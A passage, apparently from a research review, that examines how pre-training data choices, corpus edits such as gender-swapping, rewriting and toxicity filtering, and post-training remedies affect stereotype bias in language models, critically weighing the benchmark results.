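| 50% Dolma 1.7, 50% DCLM-Baseline | 58.56 | 61.40 |
| 25% Dolma 1.7, 75% DCLM-Baseline | 58.62 | 63.49 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15 | 61.92 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by the DCLM quality filter | 57.30 | 62.92 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by an educational filter | 52.00 | 59.97 |
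| Falcon+CC | 56.05 | 61.68 |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by the DCLM quality filter | 59.75 | 63.68 |

Removing Reddit, an obvious possible source of bias, hardly changed the overall scores. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but race scores moved in opposite directions on the two. Removing any of the tested sources from Dolma, even computer code, raised the score for physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs and for religion on StereoSet. It seems more likely that the one model trained on the full corpus happened to score low in these two small categories than that code protects a model from religious stereotypes.

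Yahia and colleagues report that mixing Dolma and DCLM-Baseline produces no steady trend. This holds on StereoSet, where training on the mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline gave a higher score than training on either corpus alone, but on CrowS-Pairs the overall score rose with every increase in the share of DCLM-Baseline, by three points in total.

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet also gave different results for quality filtering. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by the DCLM filter raised the StereoSet score on both Falcon+CC and DCLM-Baseline, but it raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.85 on DCLM-Baseline. The filter may have had less to remove from DCLM-Baseline, which its developers had already filtered in a similar way.

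A different filter, which selects pages for their educational value, produced the largest change. Keeping the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by this filter lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.15% to 55.40%, and keeping the top 3% lowered it to 52.00%. StereoSet scores also fell, but by less than two points. This is the study's best evidence that choosing documents can reduce stereotypes. However, FineWeb-Edu, a whole corpus built with that type of filter, scored a typical 57.19%. An overall score near 50% can also be an average of categories well above and well below it, and a model may score lower simply because it has learned less about language.

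### How much a new seed changes

Each recipe in the comparison had only one training run, so some of the differences between recipes will be due to chance. To see how large chance differences can be, Yahia and colleagues used ten runs of Pythia 410M, a smaller model. All ten used the same text, but different seeds changed the starting weights and the order of the documents. This table compares the standard deviations of the final scores rather than their ranges, because a range tends to grow with the number of models.

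| Benchmark and category | Items | Standard deviation across 10 seeds (points) | Standard deviation across 25 recipes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 1,677 | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 320 | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 508 | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 3.93 |
| StereoSet, overall | 2,106 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| StereoSet, race | 962 | 1.10 | 1.76 |

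If seeds matter as much in the larger models, chance accounts for about half of the variance between recipes in the overall scores. For physical appearance, scores varied more between seeds than between recipes. The highest and lowest seeds were 19.44 points apart, a difference of only 14 of the 72 pairs. Gender on CrowS-Pairs is the clearest case where the recipe seems to matter.

By the same reasoning, two runs that differ only in their seeds would typically differ by about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs (1.21 × √2). The 1.85-point fall after quality filtering could therefore easily be due to chance. The 3.70-point rise is about twice the typical difference, which is weak evidence when there are 25 recipes to compare. The 7.15-point fall with the strictest educational filter is much harder to explain by chance. These comparisons are rough because the seed runs used a smaller model and a different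 corpus. A better experiment would train every recipe with several seeds.

Developers can't solve the problem by picking a good seed either. The seed that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the seeds' ranking kept changing during training.

### Does debiasing have to happen in pre-training?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pre-training and can't rely on post-training. Their recipe results show how difficult it would be to make those changes work, since 25 different corpora produced models with broadly similar biases. Stereotypes may still form during pre-training, even if no ordinary choice of documents prevents them. A solution in pre-training also remains possible, because the people who designed the recipes selected documents for source and quality, not to reduce stereotypes. The next section covers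 a different intervention, removing or rewriting particular sentences.

Large corpora may be too alike for the choice to matter much. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of documents from four pre-training corpora by political leaning and by their stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. Every corpus had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with ratios ranging from 1.66 to 2.55. The average correlation between the corpora's stances on the eight issues was 0.96, although the strength of those stances differed on issues such as foreign policy. These results cover political stances rather than stereotypes, but they show that the overall slant can change very little when developers filter the web differently.

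Ceron and colleagues also compared each model's stances with those in its training data and found an average correlation of 0.88. They describe this as an association, not a causal effect. Because the corpora resemble each other so closely, a model's stances would probably also correlate with those in a corpus it was not trained on.

### What post-training preserves

The case against relying on post-training rests partly on the scores, which hardly moved. OLMo 2 1B scored 59.7% on CrowS-Pairs at the end of pre-training and 59.7% as a finished assistant. Yahia and colleagues also looked inside the models with activation patching, a method for finding which internal values affect an output. They put each pair of StereoSet sentences through a model three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the word for the group, which weakened the preference for the stereotype.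 In the third, they kept the noise but restored the normal values at one word in one layer, and measured how much of the preference returned:

recovery = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (normal preference − noisy preference)

The preference is the average per-token difference in log-probability between the stereotypical sentence and its counterpart. A recovery of 1 means that the restored values bring back everything the noise removed.

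The researchers compared OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B before and after post-training. Recovery followed a similar pattern across the layers in both versions of each model, differing by at most 0.17. They also put the normal values from one version into the other. At the group word in the first layer, this changed recovery by at most 0.024 compared with using the model's own values. Post-training changed the strength of the preference by between −8.9% and +14.1%, depending on the model and the type of bias. Only three of the nine changes were clearly different from zero, and all three were increases.

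This is good evidence that ordinary post-training leaves these sentence preferences in place, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence about bias in particular, because post-training barely changed the models' weights. The researchers compared matching weight matrices using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are the same apart from scale, and the median was at least 0.987 in every model. After such a small change, most internal patterns would probably look much the same.

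The noise test also shows a problem with StereoSet. In OLMo 2 1B, adding noise to the group word reduced the preference for gender stereotypes only from 0.241 to 0.145. The noise may not have hidden the group completely, but some of the remaining preference is probably there because the stereotypical word is more common or fits the sentence better. A name swap on a task avoids this problem because the two inputs differ only in the name.

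Post-training can change what an assistant writes without changing its sentence preferences. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted how often 220 occupations appeared in the same sentence as male and female terms in Dolma, then asked three versions of OLMo 7B to write about people in those occupations. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female terms in the corpus. The base model mentioned women even less often than the corpus, but both post-trained versions mentioned them much more. The version with preference training over-represented women in most occupations.

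In the instruction data, 61% of the gendered terms that occurred with occupations were male, so the shift did not simply follow the proportions in the new data. The instruction data for the newer OLMo 3 also lean male for most of the 15 occupations examined in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026). Thaler and colleagues suggest that preference training contributed, because the rejected answers were more heavily male than the accepted ones. The prompts may also have contributed, because the base model completed unfinished sentences while the other versions answered questions. After post-training, traditionally male jobs still had fewer women than other jobs. As in the pronoun tests on prompted assistants, the size of the bias changed more than its pattern across jobs.

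### Partisan text and its effect on a task

None of these corpus comparisons includes a decision about a person or a post. An older study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), did test how pre-training text affects a model's decisions on a task. The researchers continued the pre-training of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on one of six corpora of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They wanted to know whether text that is not openly hateful could still lead to unwanted biases, so they used only established media sources. To avoid creating hateful models, they also removed anything that a classifier flagged as hateful. Steed and colleagues, by contrast, had altered RoBERTa's weights directly.

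Feng and colleagues measured political leaning with the political compass test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements and gives a social and an economic score from −10 to 10. For RoBERTa, they compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree" in a blank after each statement. Training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were far smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news changed it by 0.64. Longer training on more partisan text did not push the model to an extreme. The researchers acknowledge criticism that the test's statements are vague and its scoring is unclear.

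They then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech, using the same examples and settings each time, so any difference between the classifiers must come from the added text or from chance. The table shows how well each partisan version detected hate speech against ten groups, in percent. The last column is the average for the two left-leaning versions minus the average for the two right-leaning ones.

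| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 | +1.5 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 | +1.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 | +1.4 |
| Jews | 89.85 | 89.50 | 89.74 | 89.00 | +0.3 |
| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 89.72 | +0.9 |
| Latinx people | 91.28 | 91.15 | 89.97 | 89.31 | +1.6 |
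| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 | +0.9 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 | −0.9 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 | +0.6 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 | −0.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and that right-leaning models tend to be better when the target is a dominant group such as men or White people. Their figures support the first conclusion well but the second less so, because one right-leaning version had the best score for men and the other had the worst. Most of the differences between left- and right-leaning models are also small. The version trained on left news had scores for Asian people and men that were almost six points apart, far more than the gap between left and right for any group. The gap between those two groups probably reflects the fine-tuning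 data or how hard the posts about each group are to classify.

Even so, the effect of the added text persisted after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples. The recipes mostly had no directional effect, and this study may have found one partly because its corpora were deliberately one-sided. RoBERTa was also trained on the partisan text after its original pre-training, so the results don't show what effect the same documents would have as a small part of a large corpus.

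The effect on overall accuracy was larger when the task was to detect misinformation. Balanced accuracy, which gives true and false claims equal weight, was 88.80% for the original RoBERTa, 88.61% after left-leaning news and 86.01% after right-leaning Reddit text. Left-leaning versions were better at detecting misinformation from right-leaning sources and worse with sources such as CNN and The New York Times, while the opposite was true of right-leaning versions. The left-news version scored 93.10% on Fox and 87.57% on CNN. In one example, both left-leaning versions labelled a false claim by Bernie Sanders as true, while both right-leaning versions labelled it as false. The labels were the other way round for a claim by Donald Trump.

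Feng and colleagues also combined the partisan versions into one classifier. On one of their hate speech datasets, its balanced accuracy was 90.21%, compared with 88.78% for the best single version. Combining several models often improves accuracy regardless of their training text, so a fair test of whether political variety helps would compare this classifier with a combination of RoBERTa models that had no partisan training.

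## Editing the pre-training text: swapped terms, rewritten sentences and removed toxicity

Corpora made up of different documents differ in topic, style and quality as well as in stereotypes. So when one of the 25 recipes that Yahia and colleagues compared produced a less biased model, the comparison couldn't show which of these differences was responsible. An experimenter can narrow down the cause by keeping the same documents and editing particular sentences.

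### Swapping terms in the corpus

Counterfactual data augmentation applies the idea behind name-swap tests to training data. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) describes the procedure. A program starts with a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". It copies each sentence that contains a listed word, replaces every listed word in the copy with its partner, and adds the copy to the corpus. For example, it keeps "The nurse said she was tired" and adds "The nurse said he was tired".

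In an invented example, "nurse" occurs with "she" in 900 sentences and with "he" in 100. The effect of swapping the pronouns depends on whether the new sentences replace the originals or are added to them.

| Corpus | "nurse" with "she" | "nurse" with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 |
| Swapped copies added | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Every original replaced | 100 | 900 |
| Half the originals replaced at random | about 500 | about 500 |

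Adding copies balances the counts but makes the corpus larger. Replacing every original reverses the stereotype. Replacing a random half of the originals balances the counts without making the corpus larger, but those original sentences are lost. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) call this last variant counterfactual data substitution.

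Swapping every gendered word would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth", so the 2018 paper leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to someone the text names. This exception avoids false statements but leaves biographies and much of the news unbalanced, and a model may learn many of its associations between gender and work from these texts.

### Swapped copies of Wikipedia

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) used this method on English Wikipedia. One of their examples changes "the man who pioneered the church" to "the woman who pioneered the church". They pre-trained BERT and ALBERT, a more compact variant, from scratch on the original text and the swapped copies together, then tested them on three tasks.

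In the first task, the model decides whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation between how readily the model links "she" to an occupation and the share of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. The second task uses a counterfactual pair, in which the model rates how similar "A nurse is walking" is to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". The score is the correlation between the difference in the two ratings and the share of women in the occupation. The third task uses the occupation biographies described earlier and measures how steeply the accuracy gap between men and women changes with the share of women. For each task, a score of zero means no bias.

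| Task | BERT, original | BERT, swapped copies added | ALBERT, original | ALBERT, swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Results on the biographies did not improve, which fits what Steed and colleagues found, since fine-tuning on a large set of biographies can teach the model the association again. Webster and colleagues also warn that some of the biographies have the wrong occupation label.

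The similarity task gives the best evidence that the effect of a corpus edit can survive fine-tuning, because the researchers let all the weights change. In the pronoun task, they trained only a small classifier on top of fixed pre-trained weights, so fine-tuning could not undo the edit. In the similarity task, the models did pick up gendered correlations again, but less than the original BERT did. However, the scores vary a lot, and BERT's 0.06 is an average over five fine-tuning runs with a standard deviation of 0.21. Some of the difference could also come from the pre-training run itself, because the comparison models were the publicly released BERT and ALBERT, not new runs on unedited text.

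Webster and colleagues also further pre-trained the released models on the swapped sentences alone. This changed the scores more, but sometimes so much that the correlation became negative, as we would expect from the third row of the invented example.

The word list didn't include first names, and bias linked to names hardly changed. The researchers gave BERT sentences such as "[person] studied [blank] at college" and counted how many of its top predictions for the blank were significantly associated with one gender. The count per sentence fell from 1.0 to 0.1 when the person was described by a term like "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 when the person was named.

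In a follow-up, Webster and colleagues replaced names beginning with A to M with names of a randomly chosen gender. The count for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2, and the count for names beginning with N to Z, which they left unchanged, fell from 2.5 to 2.0. They see this as a sign that the method weakens the model's representation of gender in general. But the benefit for the unchanged names was small, and it disappeared when the replacement names had the same gender as the originals.

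### Changing pronouns late in pre-training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, came closer to changing only the pronouns. They started from checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved when 7% of pre-training remained. They then repeated the rest of the training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% of training this way.

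The researchers asked the models whether "him" or "her" could replace an occupation in WinoBias sentences that fit a stereotype. Each edited model chose the stereotypical pronoun less often than its unedited counterpart, and the largest switched from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Gender bias scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased initially. The models did not become much worse at a separate test of language understanding.

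Yahia and colleagues showed that stereotypes form early in pre-training, but this experiment shows that text the model sees much later can still change them. The swap is not a remedy, because it went only one way and left almost no masculine pronouns in the final text. This also makes the WinoBias result harder to interpret. If half the stereotypical answers are "her", a model that always answers "her" scores 50%, which looks unbiased, even if it still associates nurses with women. But the largest model scored below 50%, which this can't explain, so it must have changed in some other way too.

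### A model that rewrites the people in a text

Word lists make clumsy edits. For example, one rule-based program turned "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" into "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek". In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained a model to make the edits instead. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers produced 98,583 rewritten passages, and the researchers fine-tuned BART on them. Given a passage, a target group and a word that refers to a person, the model changes everything in the passage that depends on that word. It covers gender, race and age.

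The researchers ran it on RoBERTa's pre-training corpus. They divided the text into passages of 256 tokens. For each passage, they chose a word and a new group at random, then replaced the passage with the new version. They pre-trained a model called FairBERTa on the result, once with 16 gigabytes of text and once with 160.

To test the models on tasks, they fine-tuned each one and perturbed the test inputs with the same rewriter:

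fairscore = 100 × (inputs whose predicted label changes after rewriting) / (all inputs that mention a person's group)

This is the flip rate from the section on scoring, so lower is better despite the name. The table gives averages over five tasks, in percent. The last column is for models whose fine-tuning data the researchers also rewrote.

| Model | Pre-training text | Ordinary fine-tuning data | Rewritten fine-tuning data |
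|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 16 GB, original | 4.75 | 4.08 |
| FairBERTa | 16 GB, rewritten | 4.25 | 3.39 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB, original | 4.66 | 3.23 |
| FairBERTa | 160 GB, rewritten | 3.57 | 3.19 |

With ordinary fine-tuning data, rewriting the pre-training corpus lowered the flip rate by 0.50 points for the 16-gigabyte corpus and 1.09 points for the 160-gigabyte corpus. The 16-gigabyte result is more reliable because Qian and colleagues trained both models themselves with the same settings. For 160 gigabytes, they compared FairBERTa with the RoBERTa released by its developers.

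Rewriting only the fine-tuning data worked at least as well as rewriting only the pre-training corpus and took far fewer resources. It lowered the flip rate of the released RoBERTa from 4.66% to 3.23%, and rewriting the corpus too lowered it only to 3.19%. Qian and colleagues describe the effects of the two edits as additive, which holds for the smaller corpus, but rewriting the larger corpus as well as the fine-tuning data added almost nothing.

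Some of the averages are based on very few changed answers. The published rates for film reviews are all multiples of about 0.51%, which implies roughly 196 test sentences. On that task, FairBERTa therefore changed two answers instead of five with the larger corpus, but four instead of two with the smaller one. The clearest improvement was in recognising duplicate questions, where the rate fell from 6.89% to 5.61% with the smaller corpus and from 7.60% to 5.56% with the larger one.

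The test also favours FairBERTa, because the same rewriter edited its corpus and produced the test inputs. FairBERTa may have adapted to the rewriter's style as well as become less sensitive to demographic groups. A test with hand-written pairs or a different rewriter would distinguish these two effects. Another task asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and the rewriter makes mistakes such as "A 'Asian Austin Powers?'", so some changed answers may be correct. The score doesn't show which group gained from a change, and there was no control whose edits stayed within the same group.

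Upstream measures gave mixed results. On one benchmark, the share of gender descriptions that the model treated differently fell from 36.1% to 19.9% with the smaller corpus. On CrowS-Pairs, the race score moved further from 50% with the larger corpus, from 53.9% to 57.6%, and the age score moved further from 50% with the smaller one, from 50.6% to 63.2%. Average task accuracy was within 0.4 points of RoBERTa's with either corpus.

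### Small models with control runs

Pre-training a model like BERT takes more than 500 hours of GPU time, which is one reason few researchers have repeated these experiments. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used a small masked model that pre-trains in about 30 hours. Its corpus has about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, and includes children's books, subtitles and transcripts of adults talking to children. The shorter training time let them add control runs that the earlier studies lacked.

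The first experiment added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which made the corpus about 59% larger. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a larger corpus didn't mean longer training. The model trained on the larger corpus learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and it stayed clearly less biased than the model trained on the original corpus.

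For the control, they duplicated an equal number of random sentences instead. Language performance fell just as much, but bias fell only slightly. Better language models tend to have higher bias scores, and Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the two across 16 standard models. Swapping gender might therefore have reduced bias only by making the model worse at English, but the control makes that explanation unlikely. Because bias also fell slightly in the control, not all of the original reduction came from swapping gender.

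The control doesn't isolate the effect of gender, because the swapped copies are new sentences while the duplicates repeat text that the model already has. To isolate that effect, the researchers could have added paraphrases that keep each person's gender. They repeated the swapped run with four random seeds and got similar results each time.

They also ran Qian and colleagues' rewriter on the small corpus. It changed 84.9% of the passages, nearly always altering gender (79.0%) and seldom race (5.9%). Bias fell further than with swapped copies, and language performance improved slightly. The researchers suggest the rewriter added more variety and improved some badly written sentences.

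All of these bias results are averages of two upstream benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Trhlik and colleagues say their models don't understand language well enough for more demanding task-based tests. An average can also hide disagreement between the benchmarks. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) compared the two benchmarks' gender items across a set of models and found a rank correlation of only 0.33, which was not statistically significant. The correlation rose to 0.67 after they corrected faulty items and balanced the types of stereotype.

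It is uncertain whether the results would hold in larger models. Trhlik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between how their small model and BERT responded to various debiasing methods. But their statistic, canonical correlation, uses the weights that maximize the correlation, so it tends to be high when there are only a few methods to compare. Developers apply these methods after pre-training, so the figure is also only indirect evidence about corpus edits. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising methods, then checking those methods on larger models.

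### Deleting toxic sentences or rewriting them

Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences in the small corpus as toxic or hateful, despite its focus on children. Trhlik and colleagues checked 200 of them and agreed with the label in the vast majority of cases. They then trained three more models:

| Edit to the corpus | Bias | Language performance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B rewrites the toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
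| Delete the toxic sentences | Much lower | Slightly worse |
| Delete as many random harmless sentences | Fell far less than with toxic sentences deleted | Slightly worse |

The random deletions show that a smaller corpus doesn't explain the fall in bias. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that toxicity itself causes bias. They may be right, but toxic sentences probably mention social groups more often than random ones do. Deleting them leaves the model with fewer sentences about those groups, so it may learn fewer associations of any kind. A better control would delete harmless sentences that mention the same groups equally often.

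The weak effect of rewriting fits this alternative, because the rewritten sentences still mention the groups, but it also has simpler explanations. The researchers told Llama to remove the toxicity without changing the meaning, so stereotypes could remain in politer words. They also suggest that Llama may have added its own biases to the text. The small difference between the results for the rewritten and original corpora could also be chance, because the researchers report repeated runs with different seeds only for the gender-swapped corpus.

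### What filters remove by mistake

Deleting toxic text from a web corpus requires an automatic filter, and filters make mistakes that affect some groups more than others. The developers of C4, a large web corpus, excluded pages that contained any word on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into clusters by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual clusters. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Among pages that mentioned the identity terms the study checked, the filter was most likely to exclude those with words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" and "gay".

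Filtering by a word list could make bias worse. If the filter removes health advice for gay men but misses insults that contain no listed word, the remaining text about gay people is more hostile on average than the original. A toxicity classifier built on a model trained on that text might then flag harmless comments that contain the word "gay", unless the fine-tuning data corrected the bias.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that C4's blocklist is also one of the filters that remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. Neither CrowS-Pairs nor StereoSet tests for dialect bias, so a developer who relied on them could make that bias worse without noticing. Models trained on filtered text therefore need a dialect test as well.

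Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes models trained on filtered versions of the Pile, a large public corpus. Removing about 9% of the text, the most toxic part, lowered measures of toxic output by an average of 18% and accuracy at identifying toxicity by 1%. The loss of accuracy is small, but it matters to a company building a content moderation system on the model.

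### Attributes that no list covers

Lists of paired words work best for gender, because English has many pairs such as "king" and "queen". Class, disability and nationality have few natural pairs, and a text can signal any of them without using a listed word. Qian and colleagues' rewriter can't handle these either. Its racial categories come from the US census, and it has no categories for religion, disability or sexual orientation. It also has trouble with references to non-binary people, because "they" can also mean several people or someone whose gender the writer doesn't mention.

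Editing every term that a list does cover can also cause problems. Qian and colleagues' rewriter turns Queen Victoria into King Victor, who never existed, and they acknowledge that their method weakens harmless associations along with stereotypes. Parihar and colleagues attribute the loss of language ability after plain swaps to the unnatural text this produces. They fine-tuned small models on swapped text, but the slower learning in Trhlik and colleagues' first experiment could have a similar cause. In that experiment, however, duplicating random sentences did just as much damage.

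### Tests with larger models

Recent work on larger models has mostly measured toxicity rather than differences between groups. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite hateful texts, then trained four existing models on the result. Three of the four had about seven billion parameters. For GPT2-XL, the smallest, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic fell from 42% to 18%. The researchers used the same toxicity classifier to choose the rewritten texts and to score the models, which may exaggerate the improvement. The models had also already been pre-trained, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of pre-training a model on detoxified text from the start.

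*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) adds toxic text to the pre-training data instead of removing it. It trains OLMo models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which make up between 0% and 25% of the total. The main comparisons measure general knowledge and the ability to detect toxicity, so they don't show whether the models treat groups differently.

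A narrower filter might avoid some of the side effects. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) describes a program that finds mentions of social groups in web text and classifies how favourably the text portrays them. A developer could use it to remove some of the negative passages about each group and keep the neutral ones.

A developer could test whether such an edit helps at scale by repeating the last part of a large model's pre-training with and without it, as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns. The developer could then fine-tune both versions on the same data and give them the same pairs of job applications to see whether the edit changes their decisions about people.

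## Remedies that do not require a new corpus, and how to check them

Most organisations that use a language model can't edit its pre-training corpus. They can train an open model further or alter its activations as it runs, but customers of a closed assistant can usually change only the prompt and the documents they send. Each of these remedies has reduced some measured bias, but the improvement is often much smaller on a different test.

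### Training a finished model to balance its associations

Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", which a model can answer with "women" or "men". They compared the probabilities p of the two answers:

gap = | p(stereotyped) − p(opposite) | / [ p(stereotyped) + p(opposite) ]

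A gap of 0 means that the model finds both answers equally likely. The researchers then trained all of the model's weights to minimise a loss with four terms:

- The first lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer.
- The second raises the probability of the opposite answer.
- The third penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities, so that the first two terms don't overshoot.
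- The fourth penalises any change in the model's predictions on neutral questions, to preserve its general language ability.

They added the third term to an older method called unlearning. Without it, the average probability of the opposite answer in Gemma-2 rose from 0.193 to 1.000, so the bias reversed completely.

The table shows the gap before and after applying the full method, on held-out questions of the same kind and on the gender items of two other benchmarks.

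| Model | Questions about money | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.360 → 0.225 | 0.616 → 0.427 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.621 → 0.328 | 0.654 → 0.488 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.519 → 0.469 | 0.631 → 0.600 |

The gap shrank by 85% to 93% on the type of question used in training, but by only 5% to 31% on CrowS-Pairs. Even the larger reductions may be overstated. The published gaps match the difference between the two average probabilities, so opposite biases on different questions could have cancelled out.

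To test downstream bias, Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned each model to predict from personal records whether someone had a job, earned more than $50,000 a year or was a good credit risk. Three measures of fairness between men and women gave 27 comparisons across the models and datasets, and the balanced model was fairer in 23 of them.

Most of these improvements were small. In the job and income tasks, the gap between the shares of men and women who received a positive prediction fell by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and in the income task it stayed above 30 points for every model. A measure that compares men and women with the same true outcome improved by 1.0 to 3.7 points. On the credit data, the gap in positive predictions fell from 13.8 to 7.0 points for Phi but rose from 5.0 to 11.8 for Llama. That dataset covers only 1,000 people, so both changes could be due to chance.

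Combining the method with counterfactual data augmentation sometimes worked much better than using either alone. In one experiment, the researchers kept Llama's weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on its representations. The gap in job predictions was 8.4 points with the original model, 7.1 with the balanced model, 8.0 with swapped copies added to the classifier's training data, and 1.4 with both changes.

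These results differ from the older finding that upstream debiasing does not carry over to downstream tasks. Fine-tuning could easily undo the debiasing that Steed and colleagues applied to RoBERTa's representations. Arzaghi and colleagues changed the model's weights, then fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the change. Their upstream questions about money also matched the downstream decisions more closely.

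Still, the upstream score predicted the downstream benefit poorly. Phi barely improved on CrowS-Pairs, but it was the only model to become fairer in all nine of its comparisons. The study also has no downstream control in which the models get the same amount of extra training on unrelated questions, so we can't tell whether balancing the answers caused the improvement.

### Changing how the model is fine-tuned

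Organisations that fine-tune a model can add gender-swapped sentences to its training text, but swaps alone often damage the model's language ability. To debias a smaller model, Parihar and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to rewrite the swapped sentences with more context. They then measured the smaller model's uncertainty about the meaning of each new sentence and discarded the 30% with the highest uncertainty.

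With plain swaps, BERT's score for preferring meaningful sentences to meaningless ones fell from 79.87 to 68.41, but with the rewritten sentences it fell only to 78.67. The rewritten sentences had a much smaller advantage over plain swaps in reducing bias. BERT's StereoSet score for bias, where 50 means no overall preference, was 59.95 originally, 58.55 with plain swaps and 57.75 with the rewritten sentences. A different random seed can easily change such a score by a point.

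The researchers then fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on three tasks. The new method reduced bias more than plain swapping did for BERT on sentence similarity, but the two performed about equally in the other five comparisons, so the new method's main advantage is that it preserves language ability.

*AdvSumm* describes a remedy for summarisation that needs no list of names or groups. During fine-tuning, the first half of the model turns an article into a set of numbers e. A program then shifts these numbers in the direction that most increases the error L in the summary:

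e′ = e + ε × sign(∂L/∂e)

The value ε sets the size of the shift. The model learns to write the same correct summary from e′, which should make it less sensitive to small changes in the input, such as a different name.

On the name-nationality test described earlier, this lowered BART's overall hallucination rate from 5.61% to 1.76%. The rate for Asian names fell from 13.41% to 4.42% and the rate for European names from 7.55% to 1.96%, so the relative gap between them widened slightly. Results got worse for a few pairs of countries. Summary quality also fell, from 43.45 to 40.02 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

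Choosing a different model would have helped more. Flan-T5, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, had almost the same ROUGE-1 score as the debiased BART (39.99) and a hallucination rate of only 0.76%. The new training hardly changed Flan-T5's rate. A lower rate can also mean that the summaries copy more or leave out nationality, so a tester should check for both. Training only adapters or the last layer, as in the earlier BART example, is simpler but needs the same checks.

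### Asking the model to be fair

Anyone can add an instruction to a prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues tried several such instructions on the pronoun questions described in the section on prompted assistants. The table gives the average selection bias in percent, ignoring direction.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to reduce bias | 28.89 | 9.88 | 28.23 |
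| Asks for fairness | 25.83 | 11.81 | 29.72 |
| Asks first with neutral placeholders, then with the original words | 5.67 | 5.98 | 17.98 |
| States the opposite of the stereotypes | 18.05 | 28.96 | 15.48 |

(The first figure for Llama 3 8B is an average over prompts with an irrelevant sentence such as "all people are alive", because its plain baseline may be a copying error.)

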